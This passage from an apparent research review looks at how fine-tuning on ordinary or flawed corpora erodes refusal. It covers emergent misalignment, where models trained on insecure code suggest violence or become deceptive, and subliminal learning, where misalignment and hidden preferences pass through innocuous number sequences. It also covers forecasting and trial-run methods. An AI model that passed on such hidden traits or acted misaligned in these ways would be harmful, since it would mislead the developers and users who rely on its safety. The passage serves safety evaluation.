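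Their training results suggest that an average score wouldn't be enough. With 1,000 random examples, Alpaca and Dolly did about the same damage to each model. With 10,000, Dolly did more damage to all three models, and its ASR for Llama 3 was more than three times Alpaca's. The average score of a random sample hardly depends on the sample's size, so it can't explain both results. Methods that scale every gradient to the same length also discard the gradients' size, which matters because a corpus with larger gradients moves the model further.

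A forecast can also look accurate without distinguishing between corpora. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used the first training step to predict how fine-tuning on narrow datasets would move a model's responses to a set of test prompts. The predictions had a correlation near 0.8 with the actual movement, but those made from one dataset predicted another dataset's effect nearly as well. They identified the prompts on which the model changes easily. Jin and Ren similarly found that some documents are easily forgotten whatever the model learns next.

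One result modestly suggests that gradients could distinguish corpora that topic can't. Reddy and colleagues' gradient-based filter removed 19.4% of a Tulu 3 subset in the style of GSM8K but only 7.9% of NuminaMath, another set of math problems. A language model that judged the content of the same examples removed between 15% and 16% of each. This loosely fits Zhang and colleagues' results, in which GSM8K did more damage than MATH to two of three models, though NuminaMath and MATH are different datasets.

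## Can reading the data or probing the untrained model forecast it?

A direction score requires a gradient or an activation for every example, as well as reference answers to harmful requests. A developer could instead have a language model read the corpus and predict what training on it would do. This is promising because, in the parameter-dynamics study, a plain safety rating of each answer's text ranked harmless examples almost as well as the best direction score. Another method that takes little compute is to add a numerical summary of the corpus to the untrained model's activations and see how its answers change.

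Researchers have tried both methods on whole corpora, but mostly on data with deliberate flaws or hidden signals.

### Emergent misalignment

Much of this work responds to a result that few people would have predicted from the training data. As Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) describe in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make money quickly. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

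Domingues and colleagues define emergent misalignment strictly. The prompts and the misbehavior must both lie outside the field of the training data, and the change must not be just a loss of ability. A model trained on bad medical advice doesn't qualify just because it gives more bad medical advice. Emergent misalignment also differs from weakened refusal. A model with weakened refusal helps with harm when a user asks for it, while an emergently misaligned model may propose harm unasked.

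A dataset's topic is a poor guide to whether training on it will make a model less safe. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these models showed almost no emergent misalignment. Because only the answers differed, a forecast based on the prompts or the topic could not have distinguished the harmful datasets from the controls.

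Good answers may not always prevent broad misalignment, though. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on either the highest-voted or the lowest-voted answers to chemistry questions from a public question-and-answer site. Both sets caused broad misalignment, although the lowest-voted answers caused more. The result for the highest-voted answers is worrying because they resemble an ordinary specialization corpus. It may differ from the result for the controls because Domingues and colleagues trained for only one pass at a low learning rate, or because people on a forum write very differently from a chat model.

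### A benchmark for forecasts

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen and colleagues compiled more than 5,000 forecasting questions from 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes. The failure modes include some that are closely related to the safety behaviors that matter for specialization, such as complying with harmful requests, hallucinating and concealing uncertainty, and some that are less related, such as seeking power or resisting shutdown.

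The researchers wrote ten of the datasets, each to show one flaw in one field. In the finance set, for example, the answers predict exact prices with no sign of doubt. Six more contain harmless questions and answers about law, health, education, astronomy, geography and music theory. The other 16 are samples from two public instruction datasets, Dolci and UltraChat, and in ten of these the researchers made 10% to 50% of the examples flawed.

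The researchers measured each failure mode with 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned option. A model answered every question 20 times before fine-tuning and 20 times after. A case counted as damaging only if the model chose the misaligned option significantly more often after fine-tuning and the average increase exceeded $\mu + K\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the changes after training the same model on the six harmless question sets.

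$K$ was chosen separately for each model so that at most 5% of cases from held-out harmless sets would count as damaging.

The test set pairs the five most capable models with nine datasets, all of them new to the forecaster. It has 426 cases, of which 95 were damaging.

### The forecaster's four signals

Chen and colleagues' forecaster uses two language models to read the data. One samples 100 to 200 of a dataset's 1,000 examples, searches for suspicious patterns and writes a report of at most 200 words. The other reads the report and some examples, then rates from 0 to 100 how coherently the data pushes a model toward a given failure mode. The forecaster averages five of these ratings.

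It then combines four signals:

- **Base rate ($a$):** how often this failure mode appeared after fine-tuning in the training cases.
- **Coherence ($c$):** the rating for this failure mode.
- **Breadth ($m$):** the dataset's highest coherence rating for any failure mode.
- **Starting rate ($r$):** how often the model picks the misaligned option before fine-tuning.

After rescaling each signal to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the forecast probability of damage is

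$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = -1.97 + 0.96\,a - 0.50\,c + 2.40\,m - 0.19\,r.$$

A case with average values for all four signals gets a probability of 12%. The probability rises to 48% if coherence and breadth are both one standard deviation above average, and falls to 2% if both are one standard deviation below.

Breadth is the maximum of the coherence ratings, so the two signals are nearly identical (correlation 0.97), and a lower weight on one can offset a higher weight on the other. The negative weight on coherence therefore doesn't mean that coherent flaws are safer. Dropping coherence leaves the results almost unchanged.

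Breadth matters because a dataset that causes one kind of misbehavior often causes several. Breadth had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of failure modes that actually appeared.

### How much does reading the data add?

The forecaster reached an AUROC of 0.801 and a Brier score of 0.134, about 23% lower than the 0.173 from always forecasting the overall base rate. The improvement is modest, and much of it doesn't come from reading the data.

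| Forecast | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Overall base rate, always 22.3% | 0.500 | 0.173 |
| Base rate of each failure mode | 0.713 | 0.153 |
| The same, plus the model's starting rate | 0.736 | 0.148 |
| All four signals | 0.801 | 0.134 |
| Open model fine-tuned to forecast | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four signals | 0.785 | 0.206 |

Knowing which failure modes are common provides about half the reduction in the Brier score. Reading the data provides a little over a third.

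Reading the data matters more for choosing a corpus. When Chen and colleagues compared only cases with the same failure mode, the failure mode's base rate was useless because it is the same for every dataset. The AUROC was 0.70 with the starting rate added and 0.79 with the signals from reading the data.

Language models did poorly when shown 100 examples and asked for a probability. The AUROC of 17 frontier models ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. Showing two of the models more examples didn't help. Providing results from weaker models already trained on the same data did help, but this requires doing those training runs. Asking the target models to forecast their own behavior gave an AUROC of 0.448, slightly worse than chance.

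GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, ranked cases well by risk of damage when it received the four signals, but its probability estimates had a worse Brier score than predicting the overall base rate for every case.

The forecasts also depend very little on the model, because base rate, coherence and breadth are the same for every target model and the starting rate has a small weight. Chen and colleagues describe the forecaster as mostly an estimate of how hazardous a dataset is. In their training cases, differences between datasets accounted for 33% of the variation in outcomes and differences between models for 19%. Another 40% came from specific combinations of model and dataset, or from noise. Forecasts that barely change from model to model can't predict the effects of those combinations. For example, the Hindi corpus made one small model much less safe and another much safer.

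### Why the benchmark hardly tests ordinary specialization

The label discounts the drift that harmless data causes, so it can hide a large loss of refusal. Suppose training a model on the six harmless sets makes it choose harmful compliance 10 points more often on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and $K$ is 2. The threshold is then 10 + 2 × 2 = 14 points. If a medical corpus causes a rise of 13 points, the benchmark records no damage, even though a rise that large would matter to a hospital.

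The test set includes only one corpus of harmless professional material, the health questions. Of the other eight datasets, three are unaltered samples of general conversation and five contain planted flaws. A forecaster can score well by recognizing flawed answers, even if it cannot rank a radiology corpus against a corpus of consent forms. The researchers also used the health questions to help set the threshold that determines those questions' own label. When they recalculated the threshold without the health questions, eight test cases changed from harmless to damaging.

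The raw measurements may be more useful than the labels. Chen and colleagues trained most of their models on the harmless sets and recorded each model's answers before and after training. Researchers could test forecasts of ordinary drift against those changes without training new models, although six subjects would be too few to detect a weak relation.

Their experiment with unaltered UltraChat data is closer to ordinary use. They used the forecasts to guide a filter that removed 244 of 1,000 examples, then compared the result with removing 244 at random. The table shows how much fine-tuning increased misaligned choices, averaged over 15 failure modes.

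| Model | All data (points) | Guided filter (points) | Random deletion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

The filter beat random deletion for two models but not for GPT-4.1. The changes were very small for every model except Qwen. In longer conversations with GPT-4.1, the filtered data had no clear advantage over the full dataset.

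Reading the data can also miss answers that are flawed because of what they leave out. In a labeled mixture, a language model found only 2% of the examples in which an assistant deliberately gave weak help with code. The same model found 21% when it had the forecaster's report as a guide.

### Reading preference data through a model's own features

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) predicted a loss of refusal from the preference version of Dolci, a public dataset with no planted flaws. They studied preference training, which uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely. Their main model was a version of Llama-3.1-8B already fine-tuned on instructions.

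They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into features that often match recognizable concepts. They compared how often groups of features appeared in preferred and rejected answers to predict which concepts would become more or less common in the model's answers. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in the actual changes ($R^2 = 0.9$). Predictions for particular kinds of prompt were less accurate ($R^2 = 0.58$).

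The method also found examples where the preferred answer complied with an unsafe request. The researchers therefore expected refusal to weaken, and it did in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. This result is encouraging because the dataset was realistic and the warning was specific enough to act on.

But the $R^2$ compares features within one dataset, so it doesn't show that the method can rank several datasets. Ordinary specialization data also has no rejected answers to compare with, though a developer could use the model's own answers instead, as DataShield does. Even then, a medical corpus with no unsafe requests wouldn't contain the obvious warning signs found in Dolci.

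### Subliminal learning

Some training data changes a model in ways that no reader could guess from the text. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) trained a student model on number sequences written by a teacher model that preferred owls, and the student came to prefer owls too. The later journal article, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), reports that broad misalignment can pass from teacher to student in the same way.

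The effect depends on the student as well as the text. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained a Qwen model on numbers from OLMo teachers that preferred cats, dogs or tigers, and an OLMo model on numbers from Qwen teachers with the same preferences. The preferences did not transfer in either direction. A forecaster who read only the numbers could not have predicted which student they would affect.

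The outcome also depends on the training recipe. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the rank of LoRA, which is the width of its thin matrices. Before training, a Qwen model named the wolf as its favorite animal 8.9% of the time. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, it did so 1.0% of the time at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also mostly disappeared when the researchers removed the standard system prompt at test time, and the rate at rank 32 fell to 12.9%.

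Probing the untrained student can partly predict what it will learn. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* takes an activation vector for a trait from the teacher and adds it to the student before training. Traits that the vector couldn't produce in the student also didn't pass to it through training on the teacher's numbers. To use this test, a developer needs to know which trait to look for and have access to the teacher.

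The strength of the teacher's preference is a weaker predictor. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), 60 of 102 dog-loving teachers had a preference score above 0.99, but their students' scores ranged from 0.036 to 0.968. Several measures taken before training the student were strongly associated with the result, but they overlapped, so it is hard to tell which matters. The number sequences were also visibly odd. The median teacher wrote about two numbers at a time, while the original model wrote about 13. A reader might have noticed this but would have had no reason to connect it with dogs.

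In ordinary specialization, the risk comes mainly from synthetic data. If a hospital uses a less safe version of its own model to write training questions, the text might pass on that model's weaker safety behavior along with medical knowledge. But these experiments mostly tested simple preferences, and they don't show how often ordinary synthetic data weakens refusal.

### Adding the corpus's average to the model

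In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang and colleagues tried to detect such hidden effects by simulating training. They run the untrained model on the corpus and average its activation at the last token of each example. Then they give the model test prompts while adding this average, $\bar h^{(\ell)}$, to its activation $a^{(\ell)}$ at every layer $\ell$:

$$\tilde a^{(\ell)} = a^{(\ell)} + \alpha\,\bar h^{(\ell)}.$$

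The number $\alpha$ controls how strongly they add it. The forecast is this altered model's rate of unsafe answers. On one GPU, forecasting a preference with Qwen3-14B took about 450 seconds, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 seconds for LoRA training.

The researchers tested the method on four datasets with hidden preferences. GPT-4o could not detect the preferences by reading the data, even when told about subliminal learning.

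| Hidden preference | Before training (%) | Forecast (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The forecasts were fairly close for pandas and the UK. For Reagan, the predicted change was in the right direction but far too small, and for New York it was in the wrong direction. Training on ordinary data without the hidden preference reduced the model's preference for New York even further, to 0.8%. Fine-tuning itself therefore seems to have caused the fall, and a method that leaves out the training process could easily miss this. Forecasts of refusal could have the same problem, since refusal often weakens after training on quite different harmless corpora.

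The method ranked the four corpora poorly in the safety tests, but this is only weak evidence against it. The actual rises ranged from 1.1 to 7.1 points, and in other experiments changing only the random seed shifted attack success rates by several points.

The choice of $\alpha$ is a more serious problem. The table shows the rate of unsafe answers for the two corpora of harmless instructions, with the untrained model's rate in the $\alpha = 0$ column.

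| Corpus | $\alpha=-2$ | $\alpha=-1$ | $\alpha=0$ | $\alpha=1$ | $\alpha=2$ | $\alpha=3$ | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some safety topics | 48.00 | 46.00 | 40.75 | 43.25 | 47.25 | 0.50 | 41.85 |
| No safety topics | 40.35 | 41.00 | 40.75 | 46.90 | 52.10 | 1.10 | 44.85 |

The published forecasts match $\alpha=2$, although $\alpha=1$ was closer to the real outcome for both corpora. So the "best result" that Wang and colleagues picked from values between 0 and 8 seems to mean the strongest effect. Their appendix describes choosing the largest $\alpha$ that keeps the model's answers coherent. At $\alpha=3$ the model mostly produced nonsense, which the safety classifier didn't count as unsafe.

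A developer could apply that rule without training the model, but the rule is biased toward predicting damage. If the rule selects the highest rate in a range that includes zero, the forecast can never fall below the starting rate. So it could not predict that a corpus would make a model safer, which happened in several experiments on ordinary data.

For the corpus with some safety topics, adding the average and subtracting it both raised the rate of unsafe answers, and subtracting raised it slightly more. If the average captured the direction in which training would push the model, subtracting it should have lowered the rate. Refusal in this model may just be easy to disturb. Random vectors lowered the rate to 35.7%, though, so not every disturbance makes the model less safe.

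An average also leaves out information that affects the damage. Two corpora with the same average activation get the same forecast, even if one mixes very different examples. The calculation omits the number of training steps, the learning rate and the choice between full fine-tuning and LoRA.

### Predicting which questions will go wrong

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used the original model's activations to predict which questions a misaligned model would answer badly. They ran the original model on 1,414 everyday questions and 320 questions about harmful subjects, and measured how strongly each question's activation pointed along each of 150 directions taken at random from other activations. They then used a regression to predict the safety score of the fine-tuned model's answer from these 150 numbers.

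The predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation on questions not used to fit the regression. A model's weak points therefore depend partly on how it represented the questions before fine-tuning.

The regression can't yet forecast the effect of a new corpus, because fitting it requires safety scores from the fine-tuned model on other questions. It may be mainly useful for testing. A developer who had fitted it on earlier models could choose questions that a new model is likely to fail, and so detect damage with fewer questions. That would work only if models tend to fail the same questions after different kinds of training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that the scores also depended on the training data, so questions chosen with one corpus might miss the damage from another.

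## When is a short trial run worth more than a forecast?

A developer who doubts a forecast can train the model briefly on the corpus and test the result. This is cheap for small models. Fraser and colleagues paid OpenAI $17.42 to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini for five passes over about 14,600 Alpaca examples, and $37.95 to do the same with as many Dolly examples, which are longer. At those prices, a hospital could train on five candidate corpora, with three seeds each, for less than $600. A forecast can't save much money in that case, though it could for a very large model or dozens of corpora.

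A trial run is usually smaller than the full one, so its value depends on whether its result carries over.

### Trying the corpus on another model

Chen and colleagues gave three frontier language models a table showing how weaker models had changed after training on the same dataset. This raised the AUROC of the frontier models' forecasts from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76. Results from a single weaker model provided most of the gain, and there was no further gain beyond about seven models.

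This result is still modest, because the base rate of each failure mode alone predicted nearly as well, and the forecaster with four signals did better without any training on the dataset. That forecaster didn't use the weaker models' results, so combining them with its four signals might work better than using either alone.

A trial on a weaker model can also be falsely reassuring. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two of the open models became significantly more misaligned than their secure-code copies under both random seeds, and each has more than 200 billion parameters. The models with 8 billion parameters or fewer showed no significant effect. A trial on one of them would not have revealed that the same data made DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671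 billion parameters, much more misaligned.

Models also differ in how well their safety training survives fine-tuning. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) fine-tuned several models on 400 harmless conversations and scored the harmfulness of their answers from 0 to 1. Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 0.12 afterwards. A model that had lost its original refusals and been made safe again with a small LoRA update rose from 0.09 to 0.83.

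Even the direction of a change in safety may not carry over from open models to a commercial fine-tuning service. Fraser and colleagues found that training on Alpaca and Dolly made their open models more harmful but made GPT-4o-mini less harmful. They suspect that OpenAI had added safeguards, and a safety evaluation did appear in the training log. A trial should therefore use the same model and service that the developer plans to use.

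### Making the run smaller

*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) tested whether small models can rank data mixtures for training large ones. At standard learning rates, the small and large models often ranked the mixtures differently. At rates below $10^{-4}$, the correlation between their rankings exceeded 0.92 in all three architectures.

That study measured general performance, and its solution is risky for safety tests because the learning rate affects how much safety is lost. Zhang and colleagues found much more safety loss at a higher rate, so a trial at a low rate could badly underestimate the loss from a full run at a higher one. It could even rank corpora wrongly if one of them slightly strengthens refusal at the low rate but disrupts it at the higher rate. It is safer to keep the planned learning rate and schedule and stop after fewer steps.

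### Stopping before the damage

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested checkpoints saved during training, and they repeated the experiment with reckless medical advice. For each run that ended in damage, they looked for the latest checkpoint at which the model was not significantly worse than its comparison copy. The table shows the number of runs in which the model had already made at least 90% of its training progress by that checkpoint, measured by task skill for code and by training loss for medicine.

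| Training data | Behavior | Runs with damage | Avoidable with at least 90% of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | General alignment | 7 | 5 |
| Insecure code | TruthfulQA | 13 | 11 |
| Reckless medical advice | General alignment | 12 | 0 |
| Reckless medical advice | TruthfulQA | 7 | 4 |

With insecure code, models usually learned the task before they became broadly misaligned. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, when it still showed no significant misalignment. With the medical advice, general misalignment appeared much earlier, probably because the alignment test also includes questions about safety and harm.

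The safe stopping point varied between seeds. For Qwen3-235B, it was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other, so a developer can't find it in a trial and reuse it in the full run.

"Not significantly worse" is also a weak standard of safety. After full training with one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base scored 1.34 points lower than its copy on a 10-point scale, but this did not count as misalignment because the scores varied so much. A smaller difference of 1.02 points did count as misalignment for Qwen3-235B.

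Early stopping may also leave some misbehavior hidden. The researchers tested the early-stopped Qwen model with system prompts meant to bring it out. Under three of these prompts, 43% to 48% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 52% to 53% for the fully trained model and 21% to 27% for the copy trained on secure code. The early-stopped DeepSeek model was closer to its own secure-code copy.

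These results don't show that early stopping protects refusal in ordinary specialization. Comparing each model with a copy trained on secure code subtracts the loss of refusal that harmless training causes, which is the loss a hospital wants to avoid. That loss can also come early. Qi and colleagues saw most of it within ten steps, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw safety worsen over the first two passes, then mostly recover. But in Fraser and colleagues' experiments on open models, harmfulness rose or stayed level over five passes. Stopping early could select one of the least safe checkpoints, so a developer should test several.

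### Why an early clean result can mislead

As Guo and colleagues note, fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes raises a model's attack success rate (ASR) to its peak after as few as 100 examples, and a short trial would catch that. But in the LoRA runs on Alpaca described earlier, Llama was slightly safer after 100 examples and much less safe after 5,000. A developer who used the smaller run as a trial would have expected the larger one to be safe.

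Damage that accelerates is easy to miss in a short trial. If it grows with the fourth power of training time, as Springer and colleagues predict for some corpora, a trial one tenth as long as the full run shows one ten-thousandth of the final damage. If it grows with the square, the trial shows one hundredth. Neither formula has been tested for extrapolating from a short trial to a full run.

Attack success rate (ASR) can accelerate even when the underlying change is steady. Suppose training lowers the log-odds of refusing each harmful prompt from 4 to 0 at a constant rate.

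| Share of training completed | Log-odds of refusal | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 1.8 |
| 25% | 3 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 2 | 11.9 |
| 75% | 1 | 26.9 |
| 100% | 0 | 50.0 |

In a trial covering the first quarter of the run, ASR rises by only 2.9 points. Extending that rise in a straight line predicts a final ASR of about 14%, but the true figure is 50%. A developer who can read the model's token probabilities should therefore also record how strongly the model favors refusing, since this can change a lot while most refusals still hold.

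### Combining a forecast with a trial

Suppose, for illustration, that 22% of corpora are damaging, as in Chen and colleagues' test set, and that a forecast is right for 70% of the damaging corpora and 70% of the harmless ones. Their forecaster was right 69.7% of the time on a version of the test set with equal numbers of each.

Out of 1,000 corpora, this forecast flags 154 of the 220 damaging ones and 234 of the 780 harmless ones. Only 40% of the flagged corpora are damaging, and 11% of the unflagged corpora (66 of 612) are damaging too.

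Now suppose a trial run detects 80% of damaging corpora, wrongly fails 5% of harmless ones, and makes errors unrelated to the forecast's.

| Forecast | Risk before trial | Risk after clean trial | Risk after failed trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 6% | 82% |
| Flagged | 40% | 12% | 91% |
| Cleared | 11% | 2% | 66% |

A clean trial alone leaves a 6% risk, compared with 11% for a favorable forecast alone. Using both reduces the risk to about 2%, but a trial that is too short would detect less damage and leave more risk.

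A cleared corpus is often still worth testing. A $200 trial pays for itself if releasing a damaged model would cost more than about $2,300, ignoring the cost of false alarms.

The forecast is more useful for deciding what to test first. Someone looking for damaging corpora would need to test about 2.5 flagged corpora to find each one, compared with 4.5 chosen at random. A hospital that needs only one harmless corpus benefits much less, because most corpora are harmless. It would test 1.1 cleared corpora on average instead of 1.3 random ones.

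### How many prompts and seeds?

Suppose a model's true ASR rises from $p_1 = 5\%$ to $p_2 = 10\%$. If the developer tests the original and trained models on separate, independent samples of prompts, the number needed per model for an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level is

$$n \approx \frac{\left[1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right]^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2} \approx 435,$$

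where $\bar p$ is the average of the two rates. SORRY-Bench, with 440 prompts, is just large enough.

Giving both models the same prompts can reduce this number, because it removes the chance that one model gets harder prompts than the other. Only prompts on which the verdict changes then affect the measured difference. Let $b$ be the share that the model refused before training but answers afterwards, and $c$ the share that changes the other way. The number of prompts needed is

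$$n \approx \frac{\left[1.96\sqrt{b+c} + 0.84\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2}\right]^2}{(b-c)^2}.$$

If $b$ is 6% and $c$ is 1%, the rise is still 5 points, but about 217 prompts are enough. Pairing barely reduces the number of prompts needed if the two models' verdicts are unrelated. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for paired tests that also allows for several answers to each question.

Paraphrases of a question add less information than new questions, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats all paraphrases of a question as one group when it estimates uncertainty. It also cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If the true standard error is twice the reported one, a test designed to have a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of about 33%.

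More prompts can't remove the variation between training runs. If the seed shifts ASR with a standard deviation of 3 points, a trial with one seed and 435 prompts per model has about a 30% chance of detecting the 5-point rise. Even with unlimited prompts, the chance would be 38%. A trial needs several seeds because the developer wants to know what another run will do, but a final safety test doesn't need them because it examines the exact model that people will use.

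Finding no significant rise doesn't show that a model is safe. If the original and trained models each answer 5 of 100 harmful prompts, the measured rise is zero, but a 95% upper limit on the true rise is about 5 points. It is better to decide beforehand how large a rise is acceptable and require the upper limit to fall below it.

Testing many checkpoints raises the risk of false alarms. Measuring three behaviors at eight checkpoints means 24 comparisons. If these were independent and each used a 5% significance level, there would be a 71% chance of at least one false alarm. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, can correct for multiple comparisons and analyze paired or grouped prompts. When its developers reanalyzed a public leaderboard, a third of the gaps between neighboring models were not significant after correction.

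### A testing sequence for a developer

The first step in a trial run is to test the original model's refusal, honesty and calibration. All three are necessary because a refusal test alone can miss other damage. After Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o on insecure code, its refusal rate on harmful requests fell only from 99.0% to 98.1%, but its accuracy on a deception test fell from 51.4% to 26.9%. Testing the original model twice also shows how much the scores vary when nothing has changed. This step requires a few thousand answers but no training.

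The next step is to have a language model read each example in the corpus once and rate the safety of its answer, then to inspect the worst answers. Such ratings did well in the earlier comparison of ways to rank harmless examples. But *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* notes that harmless examples that weaken safety can get past toxicity filters, and Reddy and colleagues cite evidence that safety judges also struggle to detect them. A corpus with a good rating should therefore still get a trial run.

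The trial should use the intended model, the planned recipe and at least three seeds. For small models, it may be best to make the trial as long as the full run, which avoids extrapolation. Three complete runs on Dolly at the GPT-4o-mini price would cost about $114. For a large model, a shorter trial can still reveal early damage, but a clean result should count only as a reason to start the full run.

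During the full run, developers should save checkpoints often, especially near the start, and test them for safety as well as task performance. Testing eight checkpoints on 435 prompts takes about 3,500 answers per behavior. The chosen checkpoint needs another test on new prompts, because the best of eight scores is probably partly luck.

Some services don't provide enough checkpoints. When Fraser and colleagues used OpenAI's service in 2025, it saved checkpoints from only the last three of five training passes. A lower learning rate may help. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o at 3% of the default learning rate, it kept 97.7% of its task performance and avoided 76.5% of the misalignment.

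Before release, developers should test the chosen model on harmful requests from its own field, in its users' languages and with the prompt template it will use. *TRIDENT* has such requests for medicine, law and finance. Hawkins and colleagues found damage in Portuguese that an English test missed, and Lyu and colleagues saw the attack success rate change greatly with the template. Answering the prompts takes little compute, but someone who knows the field has to check some of the verdicts by hand. The developer may also need the provider's permission. OpenAI flagged Fraser and colleagues' account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of ten SORRY-Bench prompts, and the team had to finish its tests without those prompts.
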